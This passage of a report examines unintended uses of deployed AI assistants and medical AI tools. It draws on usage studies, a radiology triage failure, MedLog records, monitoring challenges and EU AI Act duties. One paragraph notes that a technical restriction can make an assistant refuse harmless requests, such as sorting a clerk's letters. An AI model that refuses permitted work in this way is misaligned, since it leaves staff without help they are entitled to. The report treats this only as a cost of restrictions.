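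People also began using OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, for work other than programming, such as drafting documents, analysing data and coordinating communication. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that growth was fastest outside its original audience of software developers. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

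The growth among non-developers started from a small base, and OpenAI encouraged it by releasing desktop apps and an update for office work. To compare growth rates, Johnston and colleagues labelled each person by their most common type of request in the month before 11 June 2026, which hides some of the change that matters most to an evaluator. A programmer whose requests were 40% office work counted as a developer, and one who had gradually moved from programming to office work counted as a non-developer for the whole period.

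### What the large usage studies found

Companies have also published broad surveys of their logs. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on personal ChatGPT plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model sorted the messages into 24 categories, and no researcher read them.

By June 2025, 73% of messages appeared unrelated to paid work, up from 53% a year earlier. Practical guidance made up about 29% of use, while writing and information-seeking each made up about 24%. Requests for tutoring or teaching, which the researchers count as practical guidance, made up 10% of all messages. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming, and 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

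Most of the shift away from work came from changes within groups of users who had signed up at the same time. Active users in each group also sent more messages over time. Chatterji and colleagues attribute this partly to better models and partly to "users slowly discovering new uses for existing capabilities". If they are right, people may keep finding uses for years, far longer than any pre-release test could last. But the average number of messages per active user also rises if light users leave, even if those who stay do nothing new.

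In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic looked specifically for emotional uses of Claude. The company stated that Claude "is not designed for emotional support and connection", so by its own account these uses were unintended. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) called the study Anthropic's first formal acknowledgement of such uses.

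The researchers began with about 4.5 million conversations on free and Pro accounts and excluded requests for writing, such as stories. They then kept conversations in which people sought advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or role play for emotional or psychological reasons. This left 131,484, or 2.9% of the total. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%. Some long conversations began as counselling or coaching and turned into companionship. An evaluator who read only the opening messages would have missed this change. After the study, Anthropic began working with ThroughLine, which specialises in online crisis support.

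Use has continued to spread beyond the most common tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that the top ten tasks made up 19% of traffic on Claude.ai in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. A company that tested only those ten tasks would have covered less than a fifth of February's traffic.

The results also depend on when conversations are sampled. Anthropic's June 2026 report used conversations from every day instead of a single week. Personal conversations made up about 35% of chat and Cowork use on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people used them more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. Sampling only office hours would underestimate all three uses.

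### Why the figures disagree

The highest of four figures for personal or emotional use is more than a hundred times the lowest. It comes from *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which analyzes chats in WildChat, the public collection that Chatterji and colleagues used to check their classifiers.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Weekly users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
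| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Claude conversations with an emotional or psychological motive | 2.9% |
| *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* | WildChat conversations for self-expression | 16.7% |

Different definitions explain much of the gap between the first three figures. Signs of unhealthy attachment are much rarer than requests for advice. Anthropic's category includes career coaching, which OpenAI's classifier might well have put under practical guidance. Anthropic also left out role play with fewer than four user messages. Because the two studies measured different things, the closeness of 1.9% and 2.9% is weaker confirmation than it looks.

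Definitions explain less of the Australian figure. Self-expression in OpenAI's scheme also covers greetings, chitchat, games and role play, but relationships, games and role play together made up only 2.4% of messages in OpenAI's own sample. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the sample. WildChat's users were using another organisation's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's models, and had agreed to have their conversations published.

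Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship even higher, concluding in 2025 that they were the most common use of generative AI. He collected examples by hand from Reddit, Quora and online articles, which Chatterji and colleagues think gave an unrepresentative picture. Such sources are likely to underrepresent routine uses, since few people write a post about having an email corrected.

The unit of counting can matter as much as the definition. Health was 5% of ChatGPT's messages but involved 25% of its weekly users, because many people asked a health question among many other things. Chatterji and colleagues got the 1.9% for relationships by taking one message from each conversation, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. If, to use invented figures, 1.9% of conversations were about relationships and averaged 20 messages while the others averaged five, relationships would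 account for about 7% of all messages (0.38 / 5.285).

Programming accounts for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages and 33% of work-related conversations with Claude. The Claude figure is higher partly because it excludes conversations with no possible connection to an occupation. But technical help, which also includes maths and data analysis, made up only 18% of work messages to ChatGPT in July 2024 and just over 10% a year later. Most of the gap must therefore have another cause, and Chatterji and colleagues point to differences in who uses the two products.

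They also suggest that technical help declined in ChatGPT because programmers had moved to other tools, such as coding agents. So a use can disappear from one product's log while growing elsewhere. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which extends the figures to September 2026, still leaves out Codex and business accounts, and OpenAI warns that the data probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

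Personal use averages about 39% over a week in Anthropic's figures, assuming equal traffic every day, compared with 73% for ChatGPT. Part of the difference is that Anthropic counts coursework separately, while OpenAI counts homework as non-work. The samples are also a year apart.

Studies of agents disagree for similar reasons. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which examines 177,000 software tools for agents, cites a finding that programming made up 58% of the tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Johnston and colleagues cite a study that found people used an agent in Perplexity's web browser for a broad mix of work, learning, shopping and travel.

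These agents serve different people, and counting tokens gives great weight to heavy users. In Johnston and colleagues' data, fewer than 1% of active individual users of OpenAI's products used Codex in a four-week period, yet Codex produced 16.5% of the output tokens. A new use that thousands of people each try once would hardly show up in a token count.

A list of categories can also hide personal uses. Chatterji and colleagues sorted all their messages, including the personal ones, into work activities from a US survey of occupations, much as Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft had done. The largest category was getting information, with 19.3% of messages. Questions about a rash and about a competitor's prices could both fall into that category.

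### Companies as the source of their own figures

OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to study, what to leave out and when to publish. They have more reason to show that people find their products useful than to look for uses that embarrass them.

Some exclusions protect privacy but probably also remove harmful uses. Chatterji and colleagues left out people who gave their age as under 18, accounts OpenAI had banned and conversations users had deleted. Anthropic acknowledged that its emotional-use study did not examine whether Claude reinforced delusions, and that it could not detect dependence because it did not follow individual people.

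The companies do publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank, though the company published it after publicly withdrawing the update. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave only percentages for such cases, but for health questions it also gave the number of people. Based on the 800 million regular users it reported in January, 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

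Companies often present welcome uses in a more flattering way. *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, which also asks the US government to change how it regulates medical AI, emphasises that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside clinic hours (8 am to 5 pm). If clinics open five days a week, 73% of all hours fall outside those times, and if they open every day, 62.5% do. The figure would therefore be roughly the same if people asked health questions evenly around the clock. People sleep during many of those hours, so the figure may still be notable, but it would be more informative alongside the equivalent figure for conversations about recipes or homework.

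How fast a use appears to be growing can depend on the trend's starting date. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) named multimedia, such as making and analysing images, as the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT, at 7.8% of messages. Chatterji and colleagues had already found a share of just over 7% a year earlier.

Outside researchers can check some of this by asking people to share their own chat histories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) took this approach because outsiders can't see what the categories in the companies' reports include. Its participants, from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, did small online jobs for pay and were paid to share their histories. Two-thirds were men, so the share of their chats in each category may not match that of other users.

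*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), another study of people's conversations, found that people treated ChatGPT as a companion less often than as an assistant, but that companion use was gradually increasing. Many of the companion conversations were about mental health. People who donate their chat histories may withhold their most embarrassing conversations, so such studies can easily miss the same private uses that companies have reason to play down.

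## What should follow when an unintended use is found?

If the council's evaluator finds clerks using the assistant to rank repair requests, the council can test the use and adopt it, change the training or instructions, add technical restrictions, or leave the use alone. OpenAI, for example, added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

To adopt the ranking of repairs as a use, rather than just allow it, the council has to test it, add it to the list of tested uses with the users and conditions of the test, and record in the function allocation who is responsible for the result.

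New instructions are easy to issue and help when operators did not know that a use was untested. They help much less when operators know this and have a good reason to carry on, for example because half of a repairs team is off sick.

A technical restriction works even when people forget their training, but it can also block harmless requests. An assistant that refuses to put cases in order will refuse to sort a clerk's own letters by date. The restriction also leaves the work undone, so the office has to decide who will do it.

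If a clerk asks the assistant to plan her week, the council can reasonably leave that use alone. It should still record the decision and what would make it reconsider, such as other teams starting to use the assistant to plan tenants' appointments.

### Choosing a response

The council should start by asking whether anyone could get hurt before it reaches a decision. If so, it should pause the use or have a person check every result, and set a date for the decision so that a temporary ban doesn't become permanent through neglect. It can then work through four questions:

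1. How bad could a mistake be, and would anyone catch it in time?
2. How many people does the use affect, and is it spreading?
3. What do people gain compared with the old way of doing the work?
4. Do existing tests cover this task, with these users and under these conditions?

If existing tests cover the use and the results were good, the council can adopt it at once. If they don't, and a mistake could do serious harm while the use brings little benefit, the council should restrict it. When both the possible harm and the benefit are large, it makes sense to keep a human check in place while the evaluator tests the use. When the possible harm is minor, the response depends mostly on how many clerks use the system this way. The council can ignore one clerk's habit, but a habit shared by 200 clerks calls for clear instructions and a small test.

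| Finding | Possible harm | Reach | Benefit | Tested? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking repair requests | A dangerous boiler waits | All tenants | 2.5 hours a day | No | Keep a human check, test, then adopt |
| Translating tenants' letters | A tenant misses a deadline | A few tenants a week | Three days' less waiting | In two languages | Adopt for those two, and instruct clerks to use the translator for others |
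| Judging medical evidence for rehousing | A sick tenant loses a home | A few tenants a month | Small | No | Restrict |
| Planning a clerk's week | A missed meeting | One clerk | Small | No | Leave alone |
| Telephoning tenants about late rent | Bad debt advice | Dozens of tenants | Earlier help | Not applicable | Train the clerk or give the calls to a debt adviser |

The telephone calls are an extra task that doesn't involve the assistant, so changing the assistant would have no effect on them.

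A rough calculation can show how much testing a use needs. Let *b* be the benefit of one ranking, *h* the harm when a ranking puts a dangerous repair too low, and *q* the chance of this in any one ranking. On average, the use does more good than harm if *q* is below *b*/*h*. If a ranking saves £50 of staff time and a missed danger costs £50,000, *q* has to be below 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident of this from daily work alone, the council would need about 3,000 rankings without a failure, which would take more than 11 years at five a week.

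The evaluator can get an answer much faster by planting dangerous requests in old lists. If one real list in 50 contains a dangerous request, the assistant could miss up to 5% of these requests before *q* reached 1 in 1,000 (0.05 / 50). If the planted requests are as hard to spot as real ones, testing 59 lists with one planted request each and finding no misses would give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Sending every gas and electrical fault straight to a surveyor might be even cheaper than this test, and would suit managers who reasonably object to putting a price on a gas explosion.

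### A child's scan in a system for adults

*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance for British hospitals, includes a case in which an imaging tool failed a child. The guidance calls the case a hypothetical illustration in one place and an anonymised clinical example in another, so it is more useful for working through a response than as evidence that such cases are common.

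In the case, a busy hospital used an AI tool to move abnormal CT head scans to the top of the on-call radiologist's list. A child with bleeding inside the skull had a scan, but the tool was not approved for children and did not move it up. The radiologist came across the scan several hours later in the same shift. The radiographer who took it had noticed the abnormality straight away but not flagged it, assuming the tool would.

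Nobody seems to have decided to use the tool on children. Their scans went to the same list as adults' scans, and staff did not know the tool's limits. A test of its accuracy on adults would not have revealed the problem, because the delay also depended on a change in the radiographer's work. An evaluator might have found this change by including "warn the radiologist about an abnormal scan" in a function allocation and asking who would do it once the tool was in use.

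The four questions lead to a fairly clear answer here. A delay in treating a bleed in the brain can kill, every child scanned at the hospital was at risk, and no tests supported relying on the tool for children. Blocking the tool for children would not have helped alone, because their scans would still have waited in the list. The department kept the tool for adults and changed its system to put every child's head scan at the top of the list.

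Putting children's scans first works best where few patients are children. For example, if two children are scanned during a shift and each scan takes ten minutes to read, an urgent adult would wait at most 20 minutes longer. If half the patients were children, putting them all first would do little to identify the urgent cases among them. The Royal College of Radiologists also recommends a second safeguard, such as having radiographers report critical findings directly to radiologists, which would work for adults too.

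Staff reported the event internally and discussed it at local governance meetings. The case does not mention a report to the national regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. Under the same guidance, hospitals should report adverse incidents to the agency, whether or not the supplier is involved. These incidents include any event that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and a delay of several hours fits that description. A national report matters because other hospitals may have the same tool and shared list.

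In a similar case in the United States, the American College of Radiology warned in 2022 of an AI tool that had failed to detect a bleed in a child's head. Hospitals may also struggle to find out whether a tool is suitable for children, since a study cited in the British guidance found that this was unclear for 41% of devices. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore advises hospitals to ask the supplier to confirm in writing which patients and uses it has validated the tool for.

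Other problems appear only as a gradual change in the figures. In the guidance's example, disagreement between radiologists and an AI tool that detects collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. The hospital would then review the affected cases and watch the tool more closely until it understood the cause. With 100 cases in each audit, a rise of this size could easily be chance (about 1.6 standard errors), but with 400 it probably would not be (about 3.1).

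### General language models and medical devices

A hospital can set an age limit for a tool that only sorts head scans. Restricting a general language model is much harder, because even one installed for paperwork can produce a diagnosis or an urgency rating that looks like the output of a regulated device.

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how reliable such output is. In a San Diego trial, it recorded 3,766 answers from a language model that read patients' notes to fill in a hospital's quality report on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the model answered the same question about the same patient repeatedly, its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.9% on whether a patient had refused treatment, but 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis.

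The hospital used these answers for reporting, but a doctor who saw "severe sepsis: yes" on a screen could easily take it as a diagnosis. At that rate of agreement, two doctors who each asked once about the same patient would get different answers about 12% of the time. Agreement also does not measure accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The trial did not examine whether any doctor used the answers as diagnoses.

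Blocking the word "sepsis" would also stop the reporting. The hospital could instead label the answers as unsuitable for treatment decisions, keep them off the screens doctors use at the bedside, and give doctors a tested device for diagnosing sepsis. There is little guidance for this situation. The Royal College of Radiologists excludes language models from its advice, although it wants staff training to cover them.

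### The state of monitoring

A hospital or council can respond only to the uses it finds, and post-deployment monitoring is still at an early stage. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It also reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties that emerged from this work.

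One participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others wanted agreed thresholds that would trigger a review. Several of the problems bear directly on unintended uses:

- usage data do not establish what a user intended;
- employers don't know which systems their staff use on personal devices;
- automatic surveys tend to attract replies only from unhappy users;
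- organisations have little incentive to report incidents, and monitoring is expensive.

Questions about how people interact with AI made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected these questions. The report is a good guide to what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how many organisations monitor their systems or how well they do it.

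*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li et al., 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. This is only a rough guide to how many tools are monitored, because some hospitals may monitor the other tools themselves, and a plan does not guarantee that anyone carries it out.

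Dolin and colleagues propose replacing occasional manual checks with two kinds of statistical test. One tests whether patients seen after the tool's release differ from those seen before it. The other tests whether the tool's performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount. If the data include age, the first test could reveal that a tool for adults is receiving children's scans, though a simple age check would catch the first such scan.

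Neither test would detect a new purpose for the same output. If doctors began using a score that predicts organ failure to decide who gets a bed in intensive care, the patients and the score's accuracy could stay the same. The helicopter crews similarly changed the purpose of a warning system when they used it to find targets.

### A record of every use of medical AI

Noori and colleagues propose a standard record, called MedLog, for each time a medical AI model runs. It has nine fields:

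1. a header with the time and an identifier;
2. the model and its version;
3. the user, which may be a person or another program;
4. the patient or other subject;
5. the inputs;
6. intermediate results, such as the model's written reasoning;
7. the output;
8. what happened afterwards;
9. feedback from users.

Trials in four places ranged in size from 15 tetanus patients in Vietnam to 2.9 million recorded predictions of whether patients in New York would miss their appointments. A Swiss intensive care unit stopped sending a warning system's alarms in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside, after records showed that 16.5% of the alarms came in that hour.

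The Swiss records also showed that, among patients who went on to deteriorate within eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as their last laboratory test became older. This fault was dangerous because a doctor could have mistaken a lack of recent tests for an improvement. An earlier check had found only a minor effect because it left out many of the cases with missing measurements.

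In the four hours after an alarm, the chance of a new blood test was 74%, compared with 60% in similar periods without an alarm. Doctors may have ordered tests to check the alarms, an extra task that would be invisible work created by the system. But Noori and colleagues point out that the doctors may have ordered the tests anyway because they had noticed the same deterioration that the model detected.

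None of the four trials set out to find unintended uses, and MedLog has no separate field for why a model was used. The Canadian researchers could count off-label prescriptions only because doctors had recorded their reasons. A tenth field for the reason would fill this gap but would require some extra typing. An evaluator could already use the patient field to look up ages and compare them with the model's documentation.

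The child's scan might still be missing from such a log, because the tool may never have run on it. To find it, the evaluator would have to compare the log with a list of every scan taken. Sampling can also hide rare uses. If a hospital keeps a random 1% of its records to save space, there is a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that a use that occurred 50 times will not appear in the sample. MedLog allows hospitals to keep full records during pilots and after major updates, then switch to samples, but new uses may well appear after that switch.

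### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release according to a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. If a provider finds an unintended use through this monitoring, it can update its risk analysis to include that use.

In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national arrangements had come too late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The text of the amendments is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the main dates are now:

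| Date | What applies or is due |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Commission guidance and a template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Main rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The law firm Paul, Weiss includes medical devices among the products with the 2028 date. The British hospital in the radiology case would fall under UK rules instead.

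In practice, providers will probably not have to follow a monitoring plan until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an online guide updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. The amendments do not expressly postpone the article on monitoring, but they do postpone the high-risk rules.

A deployer that changes a system's purpose can take on much heavier duties. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a deployer that repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use assumes the obligations of a provider. If the housing manager started using the letter-drafting assistant to rank job applicants, the council would have to meet requirements written for companies that build AI systems, including the one for a monitoring plan.

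Under the amended Act, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, and it can be fined if it does not. But these duties do not apply if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The council could then have to meet a provider's obligations without the original provider's documentation. Most deployers in that position would be sensible to stop the use or buy a system whose maker supports that use.

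### Monitoring as surveillance

A log that reveals unintended uses also records a good deal about the people who work with the system. MedLog identifies clinicians by their professional number where possible, and in the Vietnamese trial it recorded whether they handled or ignored each alert. A manager could use such records to rank doctors as careless for ignoring alerts, even though ignoring a false alarm is the right thing to do. Removing names only partly solves the problem. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that times and details of activity can be enough to identify someone.

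Patients also have reason to worry, because they may not know the log exists and its records may contain their diagnoses. Attackers could use detailed records to work out whose data a company used to train a model.

Many useful checks need no information about workers. A hospital needs only the patients' ages to find out whether a tool receives children's scans. It can also monitor riskier tools more closely than others, as the Royal College of Radiologists recommends. MedLog can store references to medical records instead of copies, restrict who may read them, and delete details sooner than summaries. EU data-protection law still applies to personal data that organisations process under the AI Act.

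Protecting privacy also serves employers, because clerks who fear being logged will use their own phones instead. The council should therefore agree with staff in advance on what it will record and when it will delete the records.

These measures help, but after a serious accident the council may still come under pressure to identify the clerk who made the request, even if it promised anonymity. Deleting the details early would prevent the council from handing them over, but it would also destroy evidence of harm that takes years to appear. For high-risk uses, it is probably worth keeping the details longer and telling staff plainly that their anonymity has limits.

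### Restriction and useful discoveries

Restricting unintended uses can also prevent valuable discoveries. Practising clinicians made more than half of the drug discoveries in the survey of new therapies, and a hospital that banned every untested use would have prevented some of them. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly provided more time. That argument is about the burden of the rules in general, so it supports the objection only indirectly.

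In the drug studies, patients suffered more harm from off-label drugs when the use lacked strong evidence, which is a reason to gather evidence about new uses rather than ban them all. The council can let three clerks keep ranking repairs while a surveyor checks every list, and stop the rest until the results are in. This preserves the new use and limits the damage if it turns out to be a bad idea. Leaving all the clerks alone might help fewer people than this trial would, because busy clerks, like the doctors who found new uses for drugs, may not tell many others about it.

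The objection is harder to answer when adopting a use would make the council a provider under EU law. A small organisation might drop a good idea, or avoid looking for new uses, to escape a provider's duties. The best solution is for the maker to adopt the use, since it can spread the cost across its customers. If a proper test costs £60,000 and 30 councils want the use, each council's share is £2,000. But the maker has to hear about the use first, so councils need an easy way to report uses that work as well as those that go wrong.
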